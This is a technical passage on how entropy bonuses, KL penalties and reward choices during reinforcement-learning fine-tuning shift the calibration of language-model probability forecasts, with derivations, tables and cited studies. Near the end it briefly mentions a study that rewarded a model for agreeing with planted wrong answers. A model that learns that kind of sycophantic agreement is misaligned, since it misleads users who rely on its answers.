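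KL(π, u) = the sum, over all reports, of π(q) × log(π(q) × N)

= log N − entropy(π).

Multiplying by α and rearranging gives

α × entropy(π) = α log N − α × KL(π, u).

The first term is the same for every policy, so the bonus and the penalty have the same optimum. *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning* (Schulman, Chen and Abbeel, 2017) develops its theory for a KL penalty and recovers the standard entropy bonus by making the reference policy uniform.

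In the general tilting formula, the reference probability is now a constant and drops out:

π*(q) ∝ exp(R(q)/α).

The most likely report is therefore the one with the highest expected reward. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, that report equals the model's belief for any value of α. With a KL penalty to an ordinary reference model, the most likely report can differ from the belief.

### The Brier reward scatters the reports

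With the Brier reward, the formula becomes

π*(q) ∝ exp(−(q − p)²/α), for q between 0 and 1.

The best distribution of reports is the previous section's bell curve around the belief, with α in place of β, cut off at 0 and 1. Its variance is α/2, so its standard deviation at α = 0.01 is 7.1 percentage points.

When a policy's reports vary like this, "the report" can mean the one it gives most often (the *mode*), the average over many runs (the *mean*), or the number from one run (a *single sample*), which is what a user who asks once will see. From here on, a policy *hedges* on a question if its mean report is closer to 50 percent than the belief is.

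With a belief of 0.80 and α = 0.01, the mode is 0.80 and the mean is 0.7995, so there is practically no hedging. But about a third of single samples fall below 0.73 or above 0.87. A user who gets 0.72 might think the model is hedging, and one who gets 0.88 might think it is overconfident, although both reports come from the same policy.

The mean moves only when the curve runs into an end of the scale. For a belief of 0.95:

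| α | Share of the full bell curve above 1 | Mode | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 | 1% | 0.95 | 0.949 |
| 0.005 | 16% | 0.95 | 0.936 |
| 0.01 | 24% | 0.95 | 0.921 |

The policy can't report more than 100 percent, so the distribution of reports is missing its upper tail, and the lower tail pulls the average down. At a belief of 1, half the distribution is missing, and the mean at α = 0.01 is 0.944. Allowing only whole percentages changes these means by at most a few tenths of a percentage point.

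For beliefs well away from 0 and 1, the scatter in the reports lowers the expected Brier reward by its variance, α/2. This loss is 0.0005 at α = 0.001 and 0.005 at α = 0.01, where it is about the same as the loss from a constant error of seven percentage points. Averaging n independent reports divides the loss by n, so averaging ten reports at α = 0.01 reduces it to 0.0005. Averaging helps less near 0 and 1 because it does not remove the shift in the mean. For a belief of 0.95 at α = 0.01, a single report loses 0.0036 on average, and 0.0008 of that remains however many reports the user averages.

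Scatter can also appear as calibration error. Suppose the belief is 80 percent on every question in a test set, and 80 percent of the events happen. About 80 percent will happen among the questions where the policy reports 87, and also among those where it reports 73. With α = 0.01 and narrow groups, the ECE would be about 0.056, even though the mean report is right. If the beliefs were spread evenly over a wide range, reports of 87 would come equally often from beliefs above and below 87, and the gaps between reports and outcome frequencies would vanish in the middle of the scale. So the same α can produce quite different ECEs on different sets of questions.

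### The log reward hedges everywhere

Under the log reward, tilting the uniform distribution gives

π*(q) ∝ q^(p/α) × (1 − q)^((1 − p)/α).

This is a Beta distribution. Its peak is at p, as it has to be, and its mean is

mean report = (p/α + 1)/(1/α + 2) = (p + α)/(1 + 2α).

The formula resembles Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates a probability by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the observed counts. At α = 0.01, a belief of 0.95 is equivalent to 95 successes in 100 trials, so the mean report is 96/102, or about 0.941.

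The mean also equals p + w(0.5 − p), where w = 2α/(1 + 2α). For any belief p other than 50 percent, the mean report shifts from p toward 50 percent by the same fraction w of the distance, so this is hedging in the strict sense. The shift is slight for small coefficients, with w at 0.2 percent for α = 0.001 and 2 percent for α = 0.01. A belief of 0.95 gives a mean report below 0.90 only when α is greater than about 0.06.

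The mean can move while the mode stays put because the distribution is lopsided. Near 1, the log reward falls more steeply above the belief than below it, so the tail toward 50 percent is longer. The Brier reward is symmetric around the belief, and only the cut-off makes its distribution lopsided. At α = 0.01 the two rewards compare as follows:

| Belief | Brier reward: mean report | Log reward: mean report |
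| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.80 | 0.800 | 0.794 |
| 0.95 | 0.921 | 0.941 |

The log reward shifts a forecast of 80 percent more than the Brier reward does, but shifts a forecast of 95 percent less. Forecasts under the log reward also vary less near 0 and 100 percent, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points at a belief of 95 percent and 4.0 points at 80 percent. The loss in expected log reward is again about α/2.

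### Using the bonus together with a KL penalty

Developers who use an entropy bonus often keep a KL penalty as well. The same derivation as before then gives

π*(q) ∝ π₀(q)^(β/(α + β)) × exp(R(q)/(α + β)).

The best report under both the KL penalty and the entropy bonus is the optimum for the KL penalty alone, raised to the power β/(α + β) and rescaled to sum to 1. Raising a distribution to a power below 1 flattens it without moving its peaks.

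If the reference model's reports follow a normal curve and the reward is the Brier reward, the entropy bonus doesn't move the mean either. The mean is still p + w(m − p), and the pull weight w does not depend on α. Only the variance grows, by a factor of (α + β)/β. The forecasting runs of Turtel and colleagues started with β = 0.005 and α = 0.001. With those values, in the earlier example with a belief of 0.90 and a reference spread of 0.10, the KL penalty pulls the mean report down to 0.86 with or without the bonus, and the bonus raises the standard deviation from 0.045 to 0.049.

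### Uniform over texts, not over reports

So far the bonus has acted on a list of possible reports. In a language model it acts on tokens, so the uniform distribution behind it is a distribution over texts. Several texts can contain the same report. If N(q) is the number of texts that end in the report q, and the belief doesn't depend on the reasoning, adding up their probabilities gives

π*(q) ∝ N(q) × exp(R(q)/α).

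N(q), the number of ways to write the forecast q, now weights the forecasts as a reference model would. Suppose that the model writes its forecast as a decimal with up to three places. It can write nine tenths as 0.9, 0.90 or 0.900, but there are only two ways to write 0.95 and one way to write 0.953. With a belief of 0.93 and α = 0.001, the Brier reward favours 0.95 over 0.9 by a factor of 1.65, but the extra spelling of 0.9 reduces this factor to 1.1. The spelling counts therefore pull forecasts toward round numbers, but not toward 50 percent in particular, since 0.5 has three spellings, just like 0.9.

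Reasoning matters far more than spelling. In a real model the reasoning largely determines the report, and some kinds of reasoning leave more room for variation than others, so N(q) varies between reports. If any reasoning could precede any report, N(q) would be about the same for all reports and the bell curve would return. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, one extra token of completely free choice multiplies the number of texts by 150,000. At α = 0.001 this has the same effect as an extra reward of 0.001 × log 150,000, or 0.012, which is more than a forecast loses by being ten points off. The bonus pulls forecasts toward 50 percent if the model tends to reach moderate forecasts by discussing both sides at length, and away from 50 percent if it tends to reach extreme forecasts through long lists of evidence.

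Text length also complicates the equivalence with a KL penalty, because the entropy bonus and the penalty differ by a constant for each token, and this difference grows with the number of tokens. Schulman and colleagues encountered this difference when they trained agents to play Atari games with soft Q-learning. The version with an entropy bonus seemed to do slightly better than the standard method, and the version with a KL penalty to the uniform policy did worse. They suggest that the constant may explain the benefit, since adding a positive amount at every step encourages longer games.

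A bound from Shen (2025), in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*, shows how much the space of texts can matter. One term in the bound on the lost reward is

α × log(number of possible texts ÷ number of optimal texts).

If the reasoning made no difference and only one of the 101 whole percentages were optimal, the bound would be α log 101, which is 0.0046 at α = 0.001. If only one text of 500 tokens were optimal, the bound at the same α would be about 6, which guarantees nothing because the Brier reward has a range of only 1. Forecasting lies between these two cases, because many lines of reasoning support the same forecast but most strings of tokens support none.

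Shen also ran a synthetic test with 100,000 possible actions. The bonus improved results when 10 or 15 of the actions were optimal, but not when fewer were. In mathematical reasoning, adding the bonus to GRPO brought minimal gains. To address this, Shen computes the entropy only over the tokens that are already most likely under the policy, with their probabilities rescaled to add up to 1, and adjusts the coefficient automatically. For a written forecast, with a tight enough cutoff, the implied uniform distribution would cover only the reports that are already plausible under the policy. The bonus would then widen the scatter around those reports without giving weight to the whole scale.

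### Adding each token's entropy to the loss

The formula with N(q) describes the full maximum-entropy objective, in which the bonus is the entropy of whole texts. Most code uses a simpler bonus. At each position in a sampled text, it adds α times the entropy of the next-token distribution to the training objective. *Entropy Regularizing Activation* (2025) reports that PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, puts its bonus in the objective, and that some work on language models adds it to the reward or the advantage instead.

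The sum of these token entropies, averaged over sampled texts, equals the entropy of the whole text, but the two methods have different gradients. An early token affects which positions the model reaches later, and therefore how much entropy is still to come, but the simpler method's gradient omits this effect. Schulman and colleagues compare the penalty to one on "mental effort", and say that the usual estimator counts only an action's immediate effect on this penalty, not its delayed effect. They call this estimator naive and the one that counts both effects proper. *TaylorGAN* (2020), which trains a text generator, derives the simpler form by discounting all future entropy to zero, and calls the result "biased but dense".

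The same issue arises for KL penalties. *A Comedy of Estimators* notes that researchers commonly estimate the divergence between whole texts as a sum over tokens. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, show that differentiating such a sum token by token gives at best part of the gradient, and they name TRL and Open Instruct among the open-source projects that may be affected. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) explains that the full gradient weights each token by its own divergence plus that of all later tokens, while the token-level gradient weights it only by its own. Since an entropy bonus is a KL penalty to a uniform distribution, these results apply to it too.

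For forecasts, the simpler code has a different optimum. If nothing else constrains the policy, the best distribution at each step is

π(token | text so far) ∝ exp(expected final reward after that token ÷ α).

With token entropies in the loss, the choice of each token does not take later entropy into account, so the number of texts that lead to a report no longer matters. For example, a model might have two ways to open its reasoning. One has a single continuation, which ends in a report of 90, and the other has eight continuations, which all end in a report of 70. If the belief is 0.9 and α is 0.02, the Brier reward favours 90 by a factor of exp(0.04/0.02), or 7.4. Under the full objective, the odds of 90 against 70 are 7.4 to 8, and the policy reports 90 in 48 percent of runs. With token entropies in the loss, the odds are 7.4 to 1, and it reports 90 in 88 percent of runs.

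If the forecast is a single token, the formula at that position gives exactly the bell curve from the start of this section, centred on the belief that fits the reasoning so far. So the biased implementation matches the simple theory of written forecasts more closely than the theoretically correct one.

In the reasoning, the bonus pulls every position toward a uniform choice among all 150,000 tokens. To have even odds against all the others combined, one good token must raise the expected reward by about α log 150,000, which is again 0.012 at α = 0.001. Few single tokens raise it that much, so the policy that exactly maximizes the objective writes a lot of random text.

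Training moves toward this optimum very slowly, because the push on a rare token is roughly proportional to its current probability. A KL penalty also keeps the text coherent. Suppose almost every token in the vocabulary has a reference probability of one in a billion at some position and does not affect the reward. With β = 0.005 and α = 0.001, the exponent of 5/6 raises each of these probabilities to about three in 100 million, so the unlikely tokens together have a probability of about 0.5 percent.

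*CDE* (Dai, Song and colleagues, 2025) points out another limitation of token entropy. It depends on the whole distribution, not on the token the model drew, so it is the same whether that token turns out to be right or wrong. If the policy gives 99 percent of its probability to a report of 100 and the event doesn't happen, the scoring rule penalizes the mistake, but the bonus at that position adds no specific penalty for it. Dai and colleagues prefer a bonus for texts to which the model assigns low probability, which reduces the relative reward for confident errors.

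There is little evidence on how much the choice between the two forms matters in practice. Schulman and colleagues compared them on Atari games with a coefficient of 0.01. The full version did as well as the simple one, possibly better, even though they had tuned the settings for the simple one. But these games have only a handful of actions, so the result is weak evidence about text. A coding error may matter more than the choice of form. Tang and Munos show that if the code treats the logarithm of the sampled text's probability as a loss and differentiates it, the gradient averages to zero, so an entropy bonus written this way only adds noise, whatever α the developer reports.

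### An entropy reward on stated confidences

A developer can also apply an entropy term to the stated numbers. Rodriguez and Rohrbach (2026), in *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning*, do this for models that answer a question and state their confidence. They want a system to answer the questions it is most confident about and pass the rest to a human or a stronger model. They measure *coverage at 5 percent risk*, the largest share of questions the model can answer, starting with those it is most confident about, with at most 5 percent of those answers wrong.

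Using a confidence threshold to separate good answers from bad requires fine distinctions among high confidences. Models trained with a Brier reward mostly used round values such as 0.8 and 0.9, and no threshold can separate hundreds of answers that share a confidence of 0.9. A standard entropy bonus would not help much, since it acts on all tokens and has only a weak effect on rare ones.

Rodriguez and Rohrbach instead divide the confidence scale from 0 to 1 into 100 bins and pool the answers to several questions. In their mathematics runs, each pool contains 32 answers to each of 12 questions, or 384 in total. If a share m of the pool falls in an answer's bin, that answer's raw reward is 1 − 100m. This reward is 0 if the bin contains 1 percent of the pool and −1 if it contains 2 percent, and they clip it at −1. They square the result, keep its sign, and add it to the total reward with a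 weight of 0.1. A second term rewards an answer when few others in the pool have a confidence within one percentage point of its own.

The Brier reward also has a weight of 0.1, so the two rewards can be compared before weighting. An answer alone in its bin earns 0.55, and one in a crowded bin earns −1. This gap of 1.55 is larger than the range of the Brier reward, so when confidences are bunched together, the incentive to spread them out can outweigh the incentive to be accurate.

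A standard bonus rewards variation between runs on a single question, while this term rewards an even spread of confidences over the pool. If the pool contained enough questions, a model could achieve that spread with one steady confidence per question. With only twelve questions, steady confidences would put at least 8 percent of the pool in every occupied bin, and every answer would get −1. The reward therefore also favours variation within a question, some of which is justified because different answers to the same question can deserve different confidences.

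Evenly spread confidences are calibrated only if the chances of being right are also evenly spread. On HotpotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, the trained model answered 88 percent correctly, while evenly spread confidences would average 50 percent. An entropy reward strong enough to spread the confidences evenly would therefore make the model badly underconfident on HotpotQA.

Their ablation removed the entropy reward from the mathematics runs. Coverage at 5 percent risk fell from 42.4 to 20.1 percent on mathematics benchmarks and from 15.9 to 13.7 percent on other subjects. But accuracy on the other subjects rose from 53.6 to 60.2 percent, and the error rate averaged over all levels of coverage fell from 37.7 to 34.3 percent. Another run kept both diversity terms and the Brier reward but dropped the rewards for coverage. It reached 16.3 percent coverage on mathematics, compared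 with 0.8 percent for RLCR, the method from *Beyond Binary Rewards*, and both had an average error rate of 19.3 percent. The run's finer confidence values made strict thresholds usable but did not improve the overall ranking of answers.

The ablation did not measure calibration. Rodriguez and Rohrbach report it only for the complete method, and only after they had corrected the confidences with a two-parameter curve fitted to training examples:

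| Training and test set | ECE: complete method | ECE: RLCR | Brier loss: complete method | Brier loss: RLCR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics, same domain | 0.125 | 0.087 | 0.148 | 0.166 |
| Mathematics, other subjects | 0.221 | 0.257 | 0.233 | 0.278 |
| HotpotQA, same domain | 0.080 | 0.019 | 0.098 | 0.098 |
| HotpotQA, other subjects | 0.274 | 0.274 | 0.269 | 0.273 |

Within the training domain, the ECE is worse than RLCR's even after correction, while the Brier loss is lower or equal. One would expect this if spreading the confidences made them more informative but distorted their scale. But the rewards for coverage could have the same effect, since they also depend on how an answer compares with the rest of the pool, so the effect of the entropy term can't be isolated from the table. The evaluations also used temperature 0, where the model always picks its most likely next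 token, so they would not show any variation between repeated runs on the same question.

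## Forecasts read from the model's own answer probabilities

When a model answers only "yes" or "no", the forecast q is the policy's probability of answering "yes". If the model answers immediately, anyone who can see its token probabilities can read q directly. How the KL penalty and entropy bonus move q depends on the reward. The most common reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With that reward, only these two terms can keep the optimal q away from 0 and 1.

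### Paying for right answers

If the belief is p, "yes" earns p on average and "no" earns 1 − p. The policy's expected reward is

qp + (1 − q)(1 − p) = (1 − p) + q(2p − 1).

This is a straight line in q that rises if p is above 0.5 and falls if p is below 0.5. The best q is therefore 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, so beliefs of 51 and 99 percent both lead to a forecast of 100 percent.

An entropy bonus bends the line. The slope of the entropy is −logit(q), where logit(q) = log(q/(1 − q)) is the log-odds of "yes". The total slope is zero when

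logit(q) = (2p − 1)/α.

The forecast now rises smoothly with the belief, but no single α makes the two equal. Setting q = p and solving gives α = (2p − 1)/logit(p), which is 0.47 for a belief of 0.7, 0.36 for 0.9 and 0.21 for 0.99. A compromise of α = 0.4 gives these forecasts:

| Belief | Forecast at α = 0.4 |
| --- | --- |
| 0.60 | 0.62 |
| 0.70 | 0.73 |
| 0.80 | 0.82 |
| 0.90 | 0.88 |
| 0.99 | 0.92 |

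The forecasts are slightly too extreme for beliefs between 50 and about 85 percent, and too cautious above that.

Developers use much smaller coefficients. At α = 0.001, a belief of 70 percent gives a forecast with log-odds of 400, which is effectively certainty. The forecast would fall between 1 and 99 percent only if the belief were within a quarter of a percentage point of 50 percent.

A KL penalty adds the reference model's log-odds. If q₀ is the reference model's probability of "yes", the optimum is

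logit(q) = logit(q₀) + (2p − 1)/β.

The reward multiplies the reference odds by exp((2p − 1)/β), even if those odds were already right. With p = q₀ = 0.9 and β = 1, the odds rise from 9:1 to 20:1, and the forecast rises from 90 to 95 percent. At β = 0.04, the multiplier is almost 500 million.

When a model is rewarded for right answers, the optimum without a penalty puts all probability on the most likely answer. The penalty creates the intermediate probabilities, which match the model's belief only by coincidence. When the model instead writes its forecast as a number and is scored with a proper scoring rule, reporting its belief is optimal without a penalty, and the penalty moves the optimum away from that belief.

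A run that stops early can also leave q between 0 and 1, so a forecast of 97 percent from such a run partly reflects how long training lasted. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, calculate how far a group of sampled answers moves the log-odds of a verdict under GRPO without division by the standard deviation. The average push is proportional to q(1 − q) times the gap between the two verdicts' expected rewards, which here is 2p − 1. It weakens as q approaches 0 or 1 because more groups are unanimous, and a unanimous group produces no push. At q = 0.99, about 92 percent of groups of eight are unanimous. The average push never changes direction, but if each question had its own adjustable log-odds, going from 99 to 99.9 percent would take about ten times as many steps as going from 90 to 99.

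Small differences in reward can decide which verdict a model learns to give. In one experiment, Bottman and Oblomkov rewarded one verdict 8 percent less on average than the other. After 160 steps, the models in three training runs gave the less-rewarded verdict on at most 0.2 percent of the questions where it was correct. Training on questions where the higher-rewarded verdict was correct also pushed the models toward that verdict.

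### When the model reasons first

If the model reasons before it answers, its forecast can be read as either the probability of the final "yes" token after a particular piece of reasoning or the share of runs that end in "yes". The formulas above give the share of runs, provided that the belief doesn't depend on the reasoning.

The probability of an answer at the final token can differ greatly from the share of runs that give that answer. Suppose that 70 percent of the reference model's runs argue for "yes" and then give "yes" a probability of 99.9 percent, while the rest argue for "no" and give "no" the same probability. With a belief of 0.9 in "yes" and β = 0.5, the best policy answers "yes" in 92 percent of runs. But in each run, the answer that the reasoning supports still has a probability above 99 percent at the final token, because training changes how often each kind of reasoning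 occurs and hardly changes the answer probabilities that follow it.

Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, found this pattern in three Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Before training, they sampled 64 answers to each question. Depending on the model and dataset, between 94.6 and 99.9 percent of the answers had a final-token probability above 0.99, whether or not they were right. They then replaced the reasoning behind an answer with reasoning from another question that led to a different answer. The model switched to the new answer in at least 92 percent of cases, again with a probability close to 1. They conclude that the final token only extracts the answer already reached in the reasoning.

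They also argue that reinforcement learning can't fix this, because the model produces no calibrated answers to reinforce. Even if some runs ended with a final-token probability of 80 percent, a reward for right answers would still favour 100 percent whenever the answer was more likely right than wrong.

An alternative is to ask the same question many times and count the answers. For open questions, *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) groups sampled answers by meaning, measures how spread out the groups are, and trains the policy so that this spread indicates whether an answer is right. The method relies on right answers forming one cluster while wrong ones scatter. A yes/no question has only one wrong answer, so agreement between runs is weaker evidence that the answer is right. Counting also takes more compute than reading the probabilities directly. With 100 runs, an estimate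 of a 90 percent share has a standard error of three percentage points.

### Correctness minus the stated probability

In *Narrow Decision Models*, Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026) describe a small change to the reward that makes the truthful probability the best one. Their paper is about models that return a probability for each of several given options and generate no text. The policy draws an answer, and its reward is 1 if the answer is correct or 0 if it is wrong, minus the probability the policy gave to that answer. They credit the idea to Anthony Maio, who used it to train a small open model called eve-rlcd.

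On average, "yes" earns p − q and "no" earns (1 − p) − (1 − q) = q − p. Training therefore raises q when it is below the belief p, because "yes" earns more, and lowers q when it is above p, because "no" earns more. At q = p both answers earn zero on average, so training doesn't push the forecast in either direction.

The reward also has a close connection to the Brier score. A policy gradient multiplies the reward for each sampled answer by the gradient of that answer's log-probability. Let y be the outcome, and let ∇ stand for the gradient with respect to the model's parameters. The average over both answers is

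q(y − q)∇log q + (1 − q)(q − y)∇log(1 − q)

= 2(y − q)∇q

= ∇[−(q − y)²].

This is the gradient of the Brier reward. Antunes and colleagues call it half the gradient because they sum the squared errors over all options, which counts the same error twice on a yes/no question. Averaged over outcomes, this expression becomes 2(p − q)∇q.

The derivation treats the reward as a fixed number, although it depends on q. If the code also differentiated the reward, training would maximise the average reward, which is (p − q)(2q − 1). This is highest when q is halfway between the belief and 0.5, so a belief of 0.9 would give a forecast of 0.7.

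Dividing by the group's standard deviation, as standard GRPO does, pushed written forecasts to extremes, and it breaks this method too. When the event happens, every "yes" in a group earns 1 − q and every "no" earns −(1 − q). When it doesn't happen, every "yes" earns −q and every "no" earns q. The division leaves only the signs of these rewards, so training works as if the model were rewarded for right answers, and the forecast again goes to 0 or 1. A developer who uses this reward should turn the division off.

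The reward also gives the model no incentive to find informative reasoning. If q is the final-token probability after some reasoning, the average reward for that reasoning is again (p − q)(2q − 1), which is zero whenever q = p. Until q reaches p, reasoning that leaves the model underconfident even earns more than reasoning that leaves it calibrated. With a belief of 0.9, a final-token probability of 0.7 earns 0.08 on average and one of 0.9 earns nothing.

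For yes/no events, a developer doesn't need to sample an answer. Once the outcome is known, so is the reward each answer would have earned, and the developer can apply the Brier or log reward directly to q. Antunes and colleagues do this with their own models because it has the same optimum without the noise from sampling. They recommend reinforcement learning for cases where only the chosen action reveals a result. For example, sending a document to the wrong department shows that the choice was wrong, but not which department was right.

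### What a penalty does to a truthful probability

With this reward or the Brier reward itself, the best forecast without a penalty is the belief, and a KL penalty shifts it. The penalty's slope is β(logit(q) − logit(q₀)), so the optimum satisfies

2(p − q) = β(logit(q) − logit(q₀)).

The two sides must have the same sign, so q always lies between the belief p and the reference model's probability q₀. With p = 0.9, q₀ = 0.7 and β = 0.04, q is 0.88, but the mean of a written forecast with a reference spread of 0.10 would be 0.77. Lowering β to 0.005 raises q to 0.897.

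The same coefficient has such different effects on answer probabilities and written forecasts because the KL divergence measures a different change in each. Moving the forecast from 70 to 90 percent raises the expected Brier reward by 0.04 in both cases. When the forecast is an answer probability, this move means that the policy answers "yes" in 90 percent of runs instead of 70. Both answers were already common, so the divergence is just 0.116, and at β = 0.04 the penalty is 0.005. When the forecast is a written number, the policy's bell curve of forecasts moves by two standard deviations, to numbers that the reference model rarely writes. That divergence is 2, and the penalty of 0.08 is twice the gain in reward.

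The pull weight formula from the written case also roughly works here. If "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0, the reference model's answers have a standard deviation of √(0.7 × 0.3), or 0.46. Using that as the spread s gives a pull weight of 0.09 and a forecast of 0.883, close to the exact value of 0.878. A yes/no answer therefore behaves like a written forecast from a reference model whose forecasts vary very widely.

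This protection weakens if the reference model is nearly certain. Suppose the belief is 0.8 and the reference model gives "yes" a probability of 0.999. The best forecast is then 0.81 at β = 0.005 and 0.90 at β = 0.04. This inherited miscalibration makes the forecast more extreme. Such a reference model is plausible, because the models that Yaldiz and colleagues tested were often at least this certain after reasoning.

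For an entropy bonus, q₀ is 0.5 and the condition becomes 2(p − q) = α logit(q). Every forecast other than 50 percent moves toward 50, whereas hedging in written numbers under the Brier reward is confined to the ends of the scale. The shift is slight at ordinary coefficients. A belief of 0.9 gives a forecast of 0.899 at α = 0.001 and 0.890 at α = 0.01.

### When entropy makes the probabilities right

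An entropy bonus gives exactly the right probabilities for one kind of reward. In preference training, developers usually fit the reward model using the Bradley–Terry model, in which the difference between two responses' rewards equals the log-odds that people prefer the first. If 70 percent of people prefer response A to response B, A's reward is higher by logit(0.7), or about 0.85.

With an entropy bonus, the log-odds of the two responses under the best policy equal the reward difference divided by α. For a reward of 1 or 0, the difference was 2p − 1, and no single α turns that into logit(p) for every p. Here the difference is logit(p), so α = 1 gives q = p, and the policy produces A in 70 percent of runs. Without the bonus, the best policy would produce A every time, even with a 51 to 49 majority.

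Xiao and colleagues call this preference matching. They look for a function of a response's probability that developers could add to its reward so that the optimum matches the preferences for every possible set of rewards. They prove that the function must satisfy a differential equation, whose solution is minus the logarithm of the probability, plus terms that have no effect on the optimum. The average of minus the log probability is the entropy, so entropy is essentially the only choice. A KL penalty to an ordinary reference model does not satisfy the equation.

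The coefficient α must be exactly 1 because the rewards are in units of log-odds. At α = 0.5, the preference odds would be squared, and a 70 percent majority would get 84 percent of the responses. If the developer doubled every reward, the right coefficient would be 2.

The theorem assumes that training finds the exact optimum over all possible texts, which causes problems with language models. When Xiao and colleagues applied the method to OPT-1.3B, a small model from Meta, it stopped writing natural text. Its perplexity, which is low for text to which a model assigns high probability, was 2,344, compared with about 7 after training with a KL penalty. The bonus probably again spread probability over meaningless strings of tokens. To fix this, they kept the entropy term for meaningful responses and added a heavy penalty for the rest. The divergence between the policy and the preferences then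 fell from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B, and from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B.

Random text isn't a problem for a yes/no forecast if the model must choose one of the two answers. But the reward requires log-odds, and an event's outcome is only a 1 or a 0. A developer could build such a reward from market prices, and at α = 1 the policy would learn to copy the market, but training on the prices directly would be simpler.

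### Label smoothing and confidence penalties

Supervised learning has its own versions of these penalties. A classifier usually trains on cross-entropy, which is the log reward with its sign flipped. *Label smoothing* replaces the target of 1 or 0 with a mixture that gives a weight ε to 50 percent. The average target for "yes" is then (1 − ε)p + ε/2, and this is also the best forecast. A *confidence penalty* keeps the original target but adds α times the entropy to the log reward. Its optimum satisfies

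p − q = α × q(1 − q) × logit(q).

| Belief | Label smoothing, ε = 0.1 | Confidence penalty, α = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 (rounded) |

Label smoothing and a confidence penalty both pull forecasts toward 50%, but they differ for beliefs near certainty. Label smoothing amounts to a KL penalty with the two distributions swapped, so it penalizes the divergence of the uniform distribution from the forecast, which grows without limit as the forecast approaches 0 or 1. The entropy in a confidence penalty can change by at most log 2, and the log reward outweighs it at the extremes.

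Developers use label smoothing even though it shifts the optimum, because a network that sees the same examples many times can memorise the labels and become overconfident. Smoothing trains the network to hedge, which can offset some of this overconfidence. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) lists label smoothing among established calibration methods, but describes these methods as hard to apply to language models because of the computation involved.

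Yaldiz and colleagues use a related idea in reinforcement learning. They exclude the final answer token from the GRPO objective and train it with cross-entropy instead. The target distribution puts 100 percent on the sampled answer if it is right and is uniform over all the options if it is wrong.

This looks like hedging, but with two options it isn't. Suppose that the policy draws "yes" with probability q after reasoning that supports a belief of p. The target for "yes" is 1 if the draw is "yes" and right, 0 if the draw is "no" and right, and 1/2 if the draw is wrong. The average target is

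qp + (q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p)/2 = (p + q)/2.

Cross-entropy moves q toward this average, which is halfway between q and the belief p, so training settles only at q = p. With more than two options, the same rule settles on a less confident forecast, in which each option's probability is proportional to 1/(1 − its chance of being right). If one of five options has an 80 percent chance and the others have 5 percent each, the leading option ends up with 54 percent.

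### Calibration loss in trained models

Before preference training, language models are typically well calibrated on multiple-choice questions when the forecast is the probability of an answer letter. Researchers first noticed a loss of calibration after this training. Xiao, Hou and colleagues trace the first observation to OpenAI's 2023 work on GPT-4, and report the same problem in several models and training methods. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) attributes similar findings to Kadavath and colleagues (2022) and Tian and colleagues (2023).

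Xiao, Hou and colleagues suspect that the model learns to concentrate probability on the preferred response and then does the same with answer letters, right or wrong. The formulas support the first step. With a KL coefficient of 0.1, a preference of 60 to 40 multiplies the odds of the preferred response by 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58. The theory covers only a single question, so it takes experiments to show whether the effect carries over to multiple-choice questions. In their experiments, further fine-tuning, mainly on questions with known answers, cut the ECE from between 14 and 20 percent to between 2 and 7 percent.

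The usual fix is temperature scaling, which divides all log-odds by a constant T fitted to held-out questions. For a policy trained on log-odds rewards with an entropy bonus, T = 1/α would recover the preferences exactly. For a policy trained on right and wrong answers, dividing by T only has the same effect as raising α, so the best possible result is a compromise like the one at α = 0.4 above. A fitted T may also work poorly on new questions. Antunes and colleagues fitted T to synthetic data, and on a public dataset with four options it raised the average log loss from 0.123 to 0.232.

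The theory in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) likewise ties good calibration to cross-entropy training. It predicts that models trained this way will give calibrated answers to familiar kinds of questions, as long as they can tell in advance how their answers will be distributed. It makes no such prediction for models after reinforcement learning, though it doesn't rule out that they are calibrated.

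The comparison by Yaldiz and colleagues tests the difference directly. They trained each model on 500 examples, either with supervised cross-entropy on the answer alone or with GRPO on right and wrong answers, without a KL penalty. These are the results for the 4-billion-parameter model, in percent:

| Test set | Error rate after GRPO | ECE after GRPO | ECE after supervised training | ECE after GRPO with the modified answer token |
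| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CommonsenseQA | 18.2 | 17.0 | 8.8 | 12.9 |
| OpenBookQA | 7.2 | 6.7 | 4.8 | 1.9 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 11.0 | 11.0 | 5.3 | 7.1 |
| XSTest | 12.2 | 12.2 | 8.3 | 8.9 |

A model that always assigns its answer 100 percent probability has an ECE equal to its error rate. After GRPO, ECE and error rate are almost equal, as expected from the straight-line reward. The models were about as certain before training, so GRPO didn't create the overconfidence. Their ECE fell because they made fewer mistakes with the same certainty. Unlike the GRPO models, the supervised models answered without reasoning, so the gap between the columns isn't due to the objective alone.

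Less evidence exists on how a KL penalty affects answer probabilities in practice. Sahoo trained Qwen3-8B with a KL coefficient of 0.1 and a reward for agreeing with planted wrong answers. On 1,000 ordinary multiple-choice questions, the ECE was 0.097 before training and 0.103 after, a difference well within chance. This doesn't show that the penalty protects calibration, because training lasted only 750 steps, the model resisted the planted answers from the start, and the test questions contained no planted answers.

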